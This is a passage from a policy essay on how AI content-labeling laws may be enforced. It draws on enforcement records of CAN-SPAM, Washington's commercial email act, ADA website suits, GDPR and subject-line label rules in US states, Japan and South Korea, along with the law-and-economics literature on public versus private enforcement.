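# Enforcing AI Labeling Laws: Lessons from CAN-SPAM, Web Accessibility Lawsuits and the GDPR

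## What decides whether a disclosure rule is enforced?

A disclosure rule is a law that requires a business or person to tell others something they could not easily find out, such as that an email is an advertisement, that a website collects their personal data, or that AI generated an image. Legislatures like these rules because they leave the underlying activity legal and seem cheap to obey. Enforcement varies widely. US authorities have brought few cases under the main federal law on commercial email, while private plaintiffs file thousands of lawsuits a year over websites that people with disabilities cannot use. European privacy regulators work slowly but occasionally fine a single company hundreds of millions of euros. Laws that require labels on AI-generated content are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so the older laws are the best available guide to how they will be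 enforced.

### Four bodies of law

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs commercial email in the United States. It allows unsolicited advertising but bans certain ways of sending it. *Silence of the Spam* (Rutenberg, 2011) lists the sender's main duties: use truthful sender information and subject lines, state clearly that the message is an advertisement, include a valid physical address, and provide a working way to opt out and honor opt-out requests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, is the chief enforcer. State attorneys general and internet service providers may sue over some violations, but people who receive the email may not.

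The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 civil rights law, forbids businesses open to the public from discriminating against people with disabilities. Plaintiffs argue that this covers websites, because an online shop excludes blind customers if their screen readers (software that reads a page aloud) cannot read it. The ADA is not strictly a disclosure rule, but it belongs in the comparison because anyone can inspect a page for accessibility defects, just as anyone can check for a missing label. Both the Department of Justice and disabled people who have encountered the barrier can enforce the law.

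The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organizations that handle the personal data of people in the EU. They need a lawful ground for handling the data and must tell people what they collect and why. Each country has a data protection authority that investigates violations and issues fines. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead, under a system called the "one-stop shop". Individuals can complain to an authority or sue for compensation.

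AI disclosure laws are the newest. Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, and must mark what their systems generate in a way software can detect, such as with a watermark or signed metadata. Deployers must label deepfakes and some texts in a way people can see or hear. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid system of supervision. A market surveillance authority in each member state checks AI systems already on the market and can impose fines, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems. In the United States, the rules come from the states.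 Attorneys general enforce most of them, and a few, such as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, also let injured users sue.

| Law | Main duty | Who must comply | Government enforcers | Private parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM | Honest headers, notice of advertising, opt-out | Senders of commercial email | FTC, other federal agencies, state attorneys general | Internet service providers may sue |
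| ADA | Equal access for people with disabilities | Businesses open to the public | Department of Justice | Disabled individuals may sue |
| GDPR | Lawful and transparent use of personal data | Organizations handling data of people in the EU | National data protection authorities | Individuals may complain, or sue for compensation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice of AI interaction, marking and labels | Providers and deployers | Market surveillance authorities, AI Office | Individuals may complain to an authority |
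| US state AI laws | Varies: chatbot notices, content labels | Varies by state | Mostly attorneys general | Injured users may sue in a few states |

### The money behind a lawsuit

Public enforcement is action by a government body, such as a regulator or an attorney general. A private right of action lets individuals or companies sue over a violation themselves. A legislature can provide for either or both, but a private right changes little if nobody can afford to use it, and breaches of disclosure rules tend to cause small losses, such as the few seconds a reader loses to an unlabeled advertisement.

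Statutory damages avoid this problem. The law fixes a sum for each violation, and the defendant owes it without proof of the amount of loss. Rutenberg reports that under CAN-SPAM a state can claim $250 for each unlawful message and an internet service provider between $25 and $100. For most violations, damages are capped at $2 million for a state and $1 million for a provider. A mailing of 8,000 messages reaches the state's cap, and further messages add nothing to the state's damages.

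Fee-shifting lowers the cost of suing by making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. Under the federal ADA, private plaintiffs can win only their legal fees and a court order to remove the barrier, though some state laws add damages. Plaintiffs must also have standing, which requires an injury the court recognizes. Someone who searches the web for unlabeled content but is never misled by it may not qualify.

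When violations are common and plaintiffs can collect attractive sums, some people become serial plaintiffs, filing many similar lawsuits against different defendants. Legislators who want fewer of these suits can include a cure period, which gives a violator time to fix the problem and avoid a penalty. Congress can act more broadly through preemption, which overrides state law with federal law. CAN-SPAM preempted most state statutes written specifically for commercial email, including some that were stricter than the federal act.

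### From a violation to a penalty

To enforce a disclosure rule, an agency or a private plaintiff has to notice the violation, prove it, identify the violator, reach that violator legally, and recover enough to justify the cost.

A breach is easy to notice when it is an externally visible violation, one that an outsider can establish by looking at the website, message or content. Examples include a missing opt-out link and a shop page whose pictures have no text descriptions for screen readers. Free software can find thousands of such pages. Much of what the GDPR forbids happens on a company's own servers, where it may take a leak, an insider or an inspection to reveal it. Even a breach in plain view can be hard to prove. Anyone can see that a video has no AI label, but it only needs one if an AI system made it, and it may be impossible to tell that from the video alone.

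Spammers tend to escape enforcement because they are hard to identify. Recipients notice spam, and the message itself is evidence, but senders can easily alter the header data that shows where it came from. Rutenberg recounts that this was partly why the FTC declined to build a national Do-Not-E-mail registry after Congress asked it in 2003 to study one. If the true origin is unknown, there is hardly anyone to prosecute. Even an identified sender may live in a country whose courts will not help, or may own nothing worth seizing.

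At the last step, a private plaintiff's decision depends on money, while an agency's depends on staff time, since its lawyers are salaried and take no share of what they win. Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue that agencies still have their own motives for seeking large sums, contrary to the usual inference that they care about money only as a deterrent. If so, an agency will tend to prefer one big, well-known defendant to a hundred small ones, whatever the small ones add up to.

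The chance of a penalty is the product of the odds at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcers notice one violation in ten, can prove half of those, can identify the violator in a fifth of the remaining cases, and can legally reach a tenth of those violators. The chance is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A perfect tool for identifying violators would raise it to only 0.5%, because most violations would still go unnoticed and enforcers could not prove or legally reach many of the rest.

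### Two conditions

Two inequalities turn these odds into predictions, one about the firm and one about the person who might sue it. A firm complies for fear of penalties when

p × F > g

where p is the chance of a penalty, F its size and g the gain from violating. The reasoning goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, which treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice: people offend when they expect to get more out of it than out of the alternatives. Take a firm that gains $5,000 by leaving out a required notice. The fine is $500,000 and the chance of paying it 0.1%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The expected cost is $500, and a firm that thinks only about penalties will leave the notice out. To change its mind the legislature would have to raise the fine to more than $5 million, or the regulator would have to raise the odds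 above 1%.

Although the two remedies are equivalent on paper, Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally believe that changing the probability of punishment has more effect than changing its severity. None of the prominent theories he knew could explain this belief. Offenders' ability to pay also limits how much fines can deter. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, assume that a fine beyond an offender's resources adds no deterrence. On that assumption, a $5 million fine would deter a company worth $200,000 no more than a $200,000 fine would.

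A plaintiff sues when

q × s > c

where q is the chance of recovering something, s the amount and c the cost of suing. With a 70% chance of an $8,000 settlement the claim is worth $5,600. If it costs $2,000 to bring, the plaintiff files and expects to come out $3,600 ahead. The cost matters as much as the prize. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, puts an ordinary lawyer at $250 an hour and a modest suit at 20 hours, which makes $5,000, and concludes that even people certain to win will let small losses go. At that price the $5,600 claim barely pays. It pays handsomely for a lawyer who has already filed the same complaint against fifty other websites and has only to change the names. Take away statutory damages and fee-shifting, so that s is a real loss of perhaps $20, and no realistic saving on paperwork will rescue the case.

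A disclosure rule can produce many lawsuits and still have low compliance. Suppose plaintiffs sue one violator in twenty each year, and each suit costs the defendant $15,000, with $8,000 going to the settlement and $7,000 to its own lawyers. The expected cost of violating the rule is then $750 a year. If a proper repair costs $5,000 a year, a firm guided by penalties alone will wait to be sued. The annual chance of being sued would have to rise above one in three before the repair became cheaper.

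### Too many lawsuits or too few?

Economists have long disputed whether legislatures should let private parties enforce the law. In Becker's framework, a society should not try to punish every offense, because catching offenders uses resources. It should instead hold down the combined cost of harm and enforcement. Raising a fine costs the state little compared with raising the chance of detection, so the cheap way to deter offenses is to impose heavy fines rarely.

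In 1974 the economists Becker and George Stigler proposed handing enforcement to private firms, which would keep the fines they won and pay the other side's legal expenses when they lost. Landes and Posner objected that private firms would enforce too much when fines are set high to make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose a violation does $1,000 of harm and the state chooses to catch only one violator in ten, so it sets the fine at $10,000 to make the expected penalty match the harm. Private firms would earn $10,000 per catch, so they would compete to catch more violators. If the odds of detection rose to four in ten, violators would expect to pay four times the harm they do. Landes and Posner suggest that the small budgets of public agencies limit this kind of overenforcement. The US tax authority, for example, could collect far more than it spends if Congress gave it more money.

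Landes and Posner's other objection to private enforcement applies directly to disclosure rules. Legislatures cannot foresee every case, so statutes almost always forbid some conduct that nobody meant to forbid. Police officers overlook trivial traffic offenses and building inspectors ignore outdated requirements, but a private enforcer has no reason to hold back as long as the case is profitable. Making losers pay the winner's costs would not help, because the defendant did break the rule as written. A label in the wrong corner of the screen is this sort of violation, and so is an email without a postal address from a company that everyone can find. Landes and Posner concede that officials can also use their discretion to target political opponents or spare a favored firm.

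Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that bounty hunting can also produce too little enforcement. Private enforcers must at least break even, and the better they deter violations, the less they collect. Suppose 10,000 firms are watched so closely that only 100 still break the rule. If enforcers catch half of those and collect $5,000 from each, they earn $250,000. If the monitoring costs $1 million, they go out of business and violations return. A tax-funded agency can keep operating at a loss, and should when the harm it prevents is worth more than the $1 million. Polinsky found that public enforcement is better for sufficiently harmful violations, even when it is much more expensive, provided fines can deter most offenders. When the harm is slight, private enforcement can be better.

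Shavell reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the individual plaintiff, who ignores both the costs that a suit imposes on the defendant and the courts and the benefit of deterring other potential violators. Ignoring the costs leads to suits that society would be better off without, while ignoring the deterrence means that some worthwhile suits are never brought. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does $1,000 of harm, and a $10 precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 1%. Suing costs the victim $3,000 and defending costs the injurer $2,000. No victim sues, so no injurer takes care, and the expected cost to society is $100 per potential accident. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution and the total would fall to $70, legal costs included. Disclosure rules without statutory damages fit this example well, because the harm to each person is small, the precaution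 is cheap, and no individual has a reason to bring the suit that would make others take it.

Defenders of private suits answer the worry about excessive enforcement by pointing to the agencies' limits. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, observes that many regulators lack the staff to enforce their statutes, and that the people affected by a violation are often better placed to spot it. If those people handle the cases they can see, officials are free to pursue the violations that private parties can't see. Private suits also put pressure on agencies that have become lax. Stephenson cites research in which lobbying by nuclear power companies significantly reduced the likelihood of enforcement against them. Stephenson also disputes the idea that thin budgets are a deliberate limit on enforcement, arguing that money is often just scarce and that underfunding an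 agency lets legislators escape the blame they would take for repealing the law.

Securities law, which is built around disclosure, gives this reply some support. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (2025) describes a growing reliance on private suits to police corporate disclosures while the Securities and Exchange Commission struggles with record caseloads and limited resources. Stephenson warns, though, that private suits can be wasteful and can disrupt an agency's own strategy, and that voters cannot remove the people who bring them. Stephenson proposes letting the responsible agency decide when private parties may sue, since it can see the effects and change course faster than Congress.

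The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they have different violations in mind. Overenforcement is a risk when violations are visible, numerous and technical, and each one carries fixed damages or penalties. Underenforcement is a risk when the harm is spread thinly across many people or the violator is hard to find. AI labeling laws will produce both kinds of case. A company may run a chatbot on its home page without the required notice, and an anonymous account may post a fake video without a label. A single enforcement rule will suit one of these cases badly.

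### Why firms comply when penalties are unlikely

Many firms obey a rule even when the chance of a fine is 0.1%, though hardly any would if penalties were their only reason to comply. The firm's inequality can account for this if F includes more than fines and g is measured accurately.

Customers can also punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. Landes and Posner point out that most contracts hold without a court because each side fears losing the other's future business. Shavell makes a similar point about dangerous products, whose makers lose sales whether or not anyone sues, but only as far as consumers learn about the danger. This kind of punishment therefore depends on the first of the five steps as heavily as a lawsuit does. If readers cannot tell that a company's articles came from a machine, leaving off the label does not hurt its reputation.

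Business clients can be more demanding than the public. A retailer that hires a marketing agency can write the legal requirements into the contract and ask for evidence of compliance. It can also take its account elsewhere without legal standing or proof that would satisfy a judge. In another invented example, an agency has a 10% chance of losing a $60,000 account over an unlabeled advertisement. The expected loss is $6,000, which is more than the $5,000 gain in the earlier example and twelve times the expected fine.

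The gain from breaking the rule, g, is also often close to zero. When email software inserts the opt-out link by default, leaving it out takes more work than leaving it in, and an expected fine of $500 is more than enough to deter a firm that would save $20. Similarly, when an AI image generator marks its output automatically, removing the mark takes users more work than keeping it.

None of this affects senders whose income depends on deception. A truthful label would destroy a fraudster's business, so g is all of the fraudster's revenue. Senders who forge their addresses have no reputation to lose, and Rutenberg notes that spammers care little about their public image. Low compliance costs and wary clients will persuade the firms that were never the main worry to comply, but the rest will comply only if someone can complete all five steps.

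## Why has CAN-SPAM produced so few cases?

Email recipients can check most of what CAN-SPAM requires. They can see whether a message includes a postal address and an opt-out link, and if they opt out, they can count the days until the messages stop. Yet in the Act's first two years, federal agencies, states and internet service providers together filed only about 50 cases. The worst offenders were hard to find, and recipients had no right to sue. Washington State's email law does let recipients sue, and plaintiffs filed about twice as many cases under it in a single year, though hardly anyone used it for most of its history.

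### Duties and remedies

CAN-SPAM took effect on January 1, 2004. Its ban on false headers covers even receipts and other routine messages about a purchase, while its other main duties apply only to commercial email. Senders must keep an opt-out mechanism working for at least 30 days after sending a message and must act on opt-out requests within ten business days. The Act also created five crimes, including hijacking other people's computers to send spam.

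Only enforcers listed in the Act may sue. The FTC's 2005 report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act*, names the FTC, the Department of Justice, ten other federal bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, state attorneys general, state insurance commissioners, and internet service providers. By the end of 2005, the FTC knew of no civil suits by those ten bodies or by any insurance commissioner.

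The FTC can seek civil penalties, which in 2005 ran up to $11,000 per violation. This was a real gain for the agency, which in an ordinary deception case could only ask a court to make the defendant repay customers or give up profits. States and providers can claim the capped per-message damages that Rutenberg reports. At the lowest rate of $25 a message, a provider reaches its usual $1 million cap after 40,000 messages, a small mailing for a spammer. Courts can triple these awards for aggravated violations, such as harvesting addresses from websites. The FTC thought tripling added little, because a typical case already involved thousands or millions of violations and most defendants in such cases could not have paid the original sum.

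### The record to December 2005

In those two years the FTC filed 20 civil cases against 64 known defendants. The Justice Department, the states and the providers added more than 30. Only three state attorneys general sued under the Act in federal court, each in one case, and one of them sued jointly with the FTC. The Justice Department also brought four criminal prosecutions. One sent a former America Online employee to prison for 15 months for stealing a database of customers' screen names and offering it to a spammer.

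The charges in the FTC's 20 cases suggest that it mostly pursued senders who were hiding from the people they emailed, rather than careless marketers. It alleged in 18 cases that the defendants gave no postal address or a bogus one, in 15 that they left out the opt-out notice and a working opt-out mechanism, and in 12 that they used false or misleading headers. Only two cases included a charge of ignoring opt-out requests.

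Successful cases did not always bring in the full judgment. One American spammer had sent mail through computers around the world, forwarded the proceeds to Latvia and used a Swedish contact address. The settlement suspended a $5.9 million judgment, and the spammer agreed to pay $485,000, with $215,000 due at once. Four cases over sexually explicit email brought in a total of $1.159 million in civil penalties.

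The FTC had plenty of reports of violations. In 2004, consumers forwarded about 300,000 spam messages a day to its database, or more than 100 million a year.

### Hidden and foreign senders

Spammers had other ways to hide besides forging headers. According to estimates in the FTC report, 60% to 80% of spam came from "zombies", home computers that spammers had taken over without their owners' knowledge. An investigator who traced the spam would therefore reach an owner who knew nothing about it. Domain registrations were also unreliable, because registrars seldom checked the information customers gave them. In one case, the defendants had registered their websites under a Canadian address that did not exist.

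Investigators often found it easier to trace the advertised product than the message. CAN-SPAM treats anyone who pays for a mailing as having sent it, so the FTC could sue the seller without finding the person who actually sent the email. Sellers responded by working through affiliates, who sent the spam and earned a commission on each sale. This did not protect the sellers legally, but it made investigations longer and more expensive. Congress had also written a provision against sellers who knowingly profit from spam with forged headers. The FTC never used it in those two years, because it would have had to prove that the seller knew or should have known about the forgery, which spammers are unlikely to mention to their clients.

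The FTC had further trouble pursuing spammers across borders. It could not compel a foreign registrar to reveal who owned a website. It also could not require companies to keep its information requests secret, so a target might hear of the investigation, disappear and move money abroad. The law barred the FTC from giving foreign agencies much of the evidence it had compelled, so those agencies were reluctant to share theirs. In one case, the FTC won an order against a spammer but could not share what it had learned with foreign agencies, even though an affiliate was running the same scheme from another country.

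The FTC could need foreign help even to deliver court papers. When it sued sellers of dubious diet products who lived in Australia, an Australian agency supplied information and helped serve the defendants. They did not contest the case, and the FTC won a default judgment that included $2.2 million for consumers. The FTC asked Congress for wider powers to share evidence and keep investigations confidential, and Congress granted them in the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006.

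### Would paying informants have helped?

Congress expected that spammers would be hard to find. CAN-SPAM required the FTC to design a reward for the first person who identified a violator and supplied information leading to a penalty. The reward was to be at least 20% of the money collected. This was a more modest version of the bounty system that Becker and Stigler had proposed thirty years earlier, and the government would still bring the case.

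For the FTC's *A CAN-SPAM Informant Reward System* (2004), staff interviewed 47 people at 37 organizations, collected data from seven large internet providers and hired two outside experts. The agency asked who could help with any of three difficulties it had met in earlier spam cases: finding the source of the messages, proving that a particular individual took part in or controlled a company's spamming, and obtaining money at the end of the case.

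Supporters of a bounty had in mind "cybersleuths", technically skilled volunteers who trace spam as a hobby. The FTC expected little from them. They could notice that apparently unrelated messages shared a style or a website and guess at a common author, but they could not subpoena the records needed to prove it in court. Insiders, meaning the spammers' business and personal associates, had such evidence, but by coming forward they would lose a good income and risk prosecution and retaliation. The FTC estimated that persuading them would take a reward of about $100,000, and in some cases as much as $250,000, but admitted that it could not establish the figure with any certainty.

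Congress's formula could not reliably produce rewards that large. At 20%, a $100,000 reward would require the government to collect a $500,000 penalty. The four penalty settlements that the FTC had reached by the end of 2005 averaged about $290,000, so a 20% reward would have averaged about $58,000. The FTC therefore advised Congress that any rewards should come from appropriated funds and be due once a court issued a final order, whether or not the spammer ever paid. It called the benefits of a reward program unclear and did not recommend one. Its analysis weighs against any plan to enforce rules against anonymous violators by offering the public a share of the fines, because rewards attract people who can spot a violation, while the agency needed proof of who was behind it in these cases.

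### How 89% and 3% can both be right

Measurements of compliance with CAN-SPAM from the same period seem to contradict each other. FTC staff signed up for email from 100 leading online retailers and then tried to opt out. All 100 told recipients they could opt out and gave them a way to do so, and 89% honored the request. A private audit of more than 1,000 top retailers in 2004 found that only 1.8% ignored opt-outs. But the filtering company MX Logic, which reviewed 10,000 randomly selected messages each week, found that between 0.54% and 7% complied each month during 2004, with an average of 3%.

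The retailer studies measured compliance by company, while MX Logic measured it by message, and a few spammers can send far more mail than many retailers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 retailers each send a million lawful messages a month and 20 spammers each send 160 million unlawful ones. Then 83% of senders would comply with the law, but only 3% of messages would.

The samples and tests differed too. The FTC's staff studied email they had requested from prominent merchants, the companies with the most to lose from annoying a customer. MX Logic counted a message as compliant only if it met every requirement the company tracked: a valid postal address, an opt-out mechanism, an honest subject line and a warning label on sexual material. It did not publish rates for each requirement, so its 3% cannot be compared directly with the retailers' 89%. The 3% may even be too high, because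 another filtering company had noticed spammers adding fake addresses and dead opt-out links to get past simple filters.

The FTC took the retailers' record as a success for the Act. It called a provision effective if legitimate senders had adopted it as good practice or if it made spammers easier to prosecute. By that standard, a rule can succeed even if every spammer ignores it. The FTC reasonably refused to judge the Act by the volume of spam, because better filters and changes in spammers' tactics affected that volume more than the law did. But the retailers' compliance is also weak evidence of deterrence, because the FTC itself described the opt-out rules as codifying what reputable merchants already did.

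Eleven of the 100 retailers did break the law, and they would have been easy to sue because they had known addresses and money. But an agency that can bring ten cases a year will sensibly pursue fraud and pornography before a shop that keeps sending coupons. The shop's customers had the evidence in their inboxes but could not sue. Nobody therefore enforced the Act against identifiable companies that committed minor violations, unless one of them attracted official attention.

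The Justice Department's 2024 press release, *$2.95M Penalty and Permanent Injunction Resolves Lawsuit Against Verkada Inc*, announced that Verkada, a California company that sells security cameras, would pay $2.95 million over a complaint that combined email violations with much more serious charges. The government alleged that Verkada's promotional emails lacked a clear opt-out notice and a postal address, and that the company ignored opt-out requests. It also alleged that weak security had exposed camera footage from places such as hospitals and schools, and that Verkada had misrepresented its safeguards. The press release does not divide the penalty between the two groups of claims. CAN-SPAM carries civil penalties that an ordinary deception claim lacks, so the emails may have mattered mainly because they allowed the government to demand one. A company accused only of email violations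 would have had much less reason to worry.

### Washington lets recipients sue

Washington State's Commercial Electronic Mail Act (CEMA), passed in 1998, forbids false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email. Until June 2026, it entitled recipients to $500 per message. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, recipients do not have to show that they believed the subject line, that it was about anything important, or that it cost them money.

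In 2023 two consumers sued the clothing chain Old Navy over emails that misstated how long its sales would last. The subject lines did not hide that the emails were advertisements, so the federal court asked the Washington Supreme Court whether the state's email law covered any falsehood in a subject line or only one about the email's commercial nature. On April 17, 2025, in *Brown v. Old Navy*, the state court answered that the law covered any falsehood.

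Class actions followed quickly. Sheridan, Brooks and Dicksonn (2025), in *Time to “Re:” Think Your Marketing Emails*, counted more than thirty by mid-November. Levine (2026), in *Nike, Macy’s, and Old Navy Email Lawsuits*, put the total at nearly 80 by February 13, 2026, and found only eight in all the years before the ruling. On the ruling's first anniversary, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation*, counted 105. These lawyers were defending more than a dozen of the suits and had campaigned to change the law, so their descriptions of the litigation need discounting, but their count fits the trend in the other two.

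The potential damages explain the enthusiasm for these lawsuits. One email to 5,000 Washington residents creates a potential liability of $2.5 million, and one such email a month over the four-year limitations period creates $120 million. Typical complaints concern a "limited time" sale that the retailer later extended, or a "free" gift that requires a purchase. Sheridan and colleagues knew of no plaintiff who claimed to have read the emails at issue. In *Harrison Ma v. Nike Inc* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington also noted that the plaintiff did not allege reading Nike's messages or doing anything because of them.

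Landes and Posner warned that private enforcers would pursue technical violations that officials would let pass, and Washington is an example. Before the ruling, the state attorney general's website told people to judge a subject line by comparing it with the text of the message. That guidance is no longer there. When a legislator asked an opponent of reform to name one subject line that would be safe from a lawsuit, she could not.

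Retailers' main defense has been that CAN-SPAM preempts state law. CAN-SPAM exempts state email laws that prohibit falsity or deception, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called this exception limited and narrow in *Gordon v. Virtumundo*. The retailers argue that a law goes beyond ordinary deception, and so falls outside the exception, if it does not require proof that a falsehood was important, that anyone relied on it or that it caused injury. Federal trial judges have uniformly disagreed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Washington State’s CEMA Amendment* (2026), though no appeals court had ruled by the end of June 2026.

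Standing has been a more promising defense for the retailers. In December 2025 a federal judge held that a plaintiff suing the owner of the clothing chain Aéropostale had not alleged a concrete injury. The case is before the Ninth Circuit, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back* reports that other federal judges have been putting email suits on hold until that court rules. But the standing requirement applies in federal court, and defendants had moved many of these cases there from state court, so a ruling for the retailers could simply send them back. Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reports that suits against Macy's and Audible have already been sent back.

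The legislature acted before the appeals courts did. A law signed on March 23, 2026 cut damages to $100 per message and required plaintiffs to prove that the sender knew the subject line was false or misleading, or that the circumstances made this plain. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the falsehood also concern something material to the purchase. The changes apply only to suits filed on or after June 11, 2026, and Arnold & Porter reports that plaintiffs rushed to file before then.

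### Was it the right to sue?

Washington's law and CAN-SPAM overlap heavily. Both prohibit misleading subject lines, and a national retailer sends much the same promotions to Washington as to Oregon. Law360's *A Look At The Wave Of 2025 Email Marketing Suits In Wash* attributes the difference in litigation to Washington's private right of action and statutory damages, and some evidence supports this. After *Brown*, lawyers looked for other states whose email laws let recipients sue and revived statutes that had been dormant for decades. They filed more than a dozen class actions in Maryland, a series in Indiana and, in April 2026, a first one in Florida. They could not use CAN-SPAM because it does not let recipients sue.

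The timing points to a second cause. Washington's recipients could sue long before April 2025 and seldom did.

| Law and period | Can recipients sue? | Damages per message | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM, 2004–2005 | No | $250 to states, $25–$100 to providers, usually capped | More than 50, by all enforcers |
| Washington, 1998 to April 2025 | Yes | $500 | 8 (Levine) |
| Washington, April 2025 to April 2026 | Yes | $500 | 105 (Sheridan and colleagues) |

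Levine's count of eight probably leaves out individual suits, since the site lists class actions, but even if the true count were several times larger, the rise in 2025 would still be sharp. The right to sue and the $500 stayed the same that year, but many more messages now broke the law. Under the broad reading, a plaintiff's lawyer could find violations in the ordinary marketing of almost any large retailer and prove them with two emails, one announcing that a sale ends tonight and another sent the next day extending it.

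The amount at stake and the form of the lawsuit also matter. If a modest suit costs $5,000, Shavell's figure, nobody would go to court over one $500 email. A class action combines thousands of such claims in one suit with one set of lawyers, and Washington's damages grow with each recipient, whereas CAN-SPAM's usually stop at $1 million or $2 million. Because the two laws differ in several ways, comparing them cannot show how many of the 105 suits resulted from any one difference. The fairest reading is that the wave could not have happened without a private right of action, and that the right produced little until courts made violations common and easy to prove.

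The defendants were also very different from the FTC's. Most were retailers, and the rest included hotels, restaurants and cosmetics brands, all of which put their names on their emails. Companies of this kind scored best in the compliance studies of 2004 and 2005. Washington passed its law to stop spammers from disguising junk mail, and recipients have been able to sue them for more than 25 years. But a recipient who wants to sue an anonymous sender faces the same obstacles as the FTC, and can't issue a subpoena until a case is under way or call on foreign agencies for help.

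Washington's 2026 amendment offers a cleaner test, because it keeps the right to sue but lowers the damages and raises the burden of proof. The email to 5,000 people is now worth $500,000 to a class instead of $2.5 million, and the class's lawyers must show what the retailer knew. If filings collapse, the larger damages and lighter burden of proof were probably behind much of the earlier litigation. But the rush to file before June 11 will exaggerate any fall, since it pulled forward suits that plaintiffs would have filed later. So will the movement of plaintiffs' firms to California, Florida, Indiana and Maryland, which Frankfurt Kurnit describes as a response to the changes in Washington.

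## What happened when governments required labels on email?

Washington's email law punishes false subject lines, while twenty other states required senders to put a label there, usually "ADV:" for an advertisement or "ADV:ADLT" for a sexually explicit one. These rules are the closest precedent for AI labels because they also required a mark that would let people or their software identify one kind of content. CAN-SPAM preempted the state rules on January 1, 2004, but it also required the FTC to send Congress either a plan for a national label or its reasons for opposing one. In *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005), the FTC opposed a label and summarized the limited evidence from the state laws.

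### One judgment from twenty states

Most of the state laws were months old when Congress displaced them. Colorado passed the first in 2000, four states followed in 2002, and the other fifteen passed theirs in 2003 or 2004.

The only real measurement comes from the FTC staff study *False Claims in Spam* (2003), which examined about 1,000 unsolicited advertisements. They came from messages forwarded by consumers, addresses the agency had planted online as bait, and employees' inboxes. Only 2% had "ADV" in the subject line. Two-thirds showed signs of falsity in the sender's name, the subject line or the text, so most of the senders were probably already breaking more serious rules.

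The 2% figure may understate compliance, because email sent to people in states without a label law did not need a label. The FTC counted five states with such laws in force when the study appeared: Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, South Dakota and Utah. That count seems to leave out California, whose attorney general was already suing over a missing label in September 2002. If a fifth of the messages went to people in states with a label law, at most 10% of those messages complied. Even honest senders could fail to comply, because an email address does not reveal where its owner lives, a problem Congress cited when it replaced the state laws.

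The FTC found little evidence that email providers were deleting labeled messages, which could have explained why the label was rare in inboxes. Of the six providers whose answers it reported, three had not filtered on the label, two were unsure and one, United Online, said it had.

FTC staff also contacted the attorney general's office in all twenty states. Only California had won a case that included label violations. The defendant, PW Marketing, had sent bulk email advertising a $39 guide to bulk emailing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the company left out "ADV:", gave no valid return address or toll-free number for opting out, and relayed its mail through other people's computers. Datamation reported that this was the first such suit since the state passed its spam law in 1998.

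In October 2003 the court ordered the defendants to pay $2 million, but Stanford CIS's *California Court Issues First Anti-Spam Judgment* (2003) notes that they had never appeared to defend themselves. According to Osborne Clarke's *first california spam prosecution*, one of the owners had boasted that a civil judgment was the worst officials could do to him and that he kept no assets in his own name. The case is weak evidence for the label because the state had several other charges and the defendants contested none of them.

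PW Marketing was also easier to trace than most spammers, because its emails gave a fax number and a mailing address for orders. Missouri filed two suits in 2003 that included label violations, but it could not serve court papers on the defendants in either. Officials in other states told the FTC of similar trouble. Label requirements probably made it simple for investigators to tell whether a sender had broken the law, as Arizona's legislators had expected, but investigators could already find violations in almost any spam message.

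### Japan and South Korea

From July 2002, Japan required unsolicited email advertisements nationwide to include five characters and a star in the subject line, which together meant roughly "unapproved advertisement". Two ministries shared enforcement and issued their first orders against senders only in October and November 2003, according to a Korean review of anti-spam measures in East Asia (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2004, *한국ㆍ중국ㆍ일본의 스팸메일 대응 동향*).

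The FTC cited Japanese data suggesting that spam did not decrease after the labeling rule took effect, but a survey by Japan's trade ministry (2005) found more mixed results. Between November 2001 and February 2005, spam to mobile phones fell, while people who received spam on computers went from getting 13 messages a week to almost 36. The labeling rule cannot easily explain both changes.

In 2008 Japan changed course and banned most advertising email sent without the recipient's prior consent. The trade ministry (2008) explained that violations of a rule that only required advertisers to display certain information were hard to punish, partly because advertisers left the mailing to others. Investigators often could not locate the advertisers, though most seemed to be in Japan, and the firms doing the mailing had begun moving abroad. The communications ministry, in *オプトイン方式による規制の導入* (2008),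 added that replying to a malicious sender to opt out could bring more spam.

South Korea kept the label and repeatedly rewrote it. From July 2001, advertisers had to put the Korean word for "advertisement", 광고, in the subject line. The rule did not specify an exact form, so some put a dot or a tilde between the two syllables, and others used Chinese characters. People could still read the word, but a filter looking for the standard spelling would miss it. In July 2002 the government prescribed an exact form, in parentheses, with a separate version for adult content. A misleading label could bring a fine of up to 5 million won, about $4,000 (Chung 2003, *Anti-spam regulations in Korea*). From June 2003 senders also had to add the symbol "@" to the subject line, which filters abroad could detect without processing Korean text.

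Park and colleagues give figures for the average amount of spam received per day, which can be set beside these changes.

| Period | Spam per day | Label rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.7 | The word "advertisement", from July |
| 2002 | 34.9 | Exact form in parentheses, from July |
| March 2003 | 50.0 | Unchanged |
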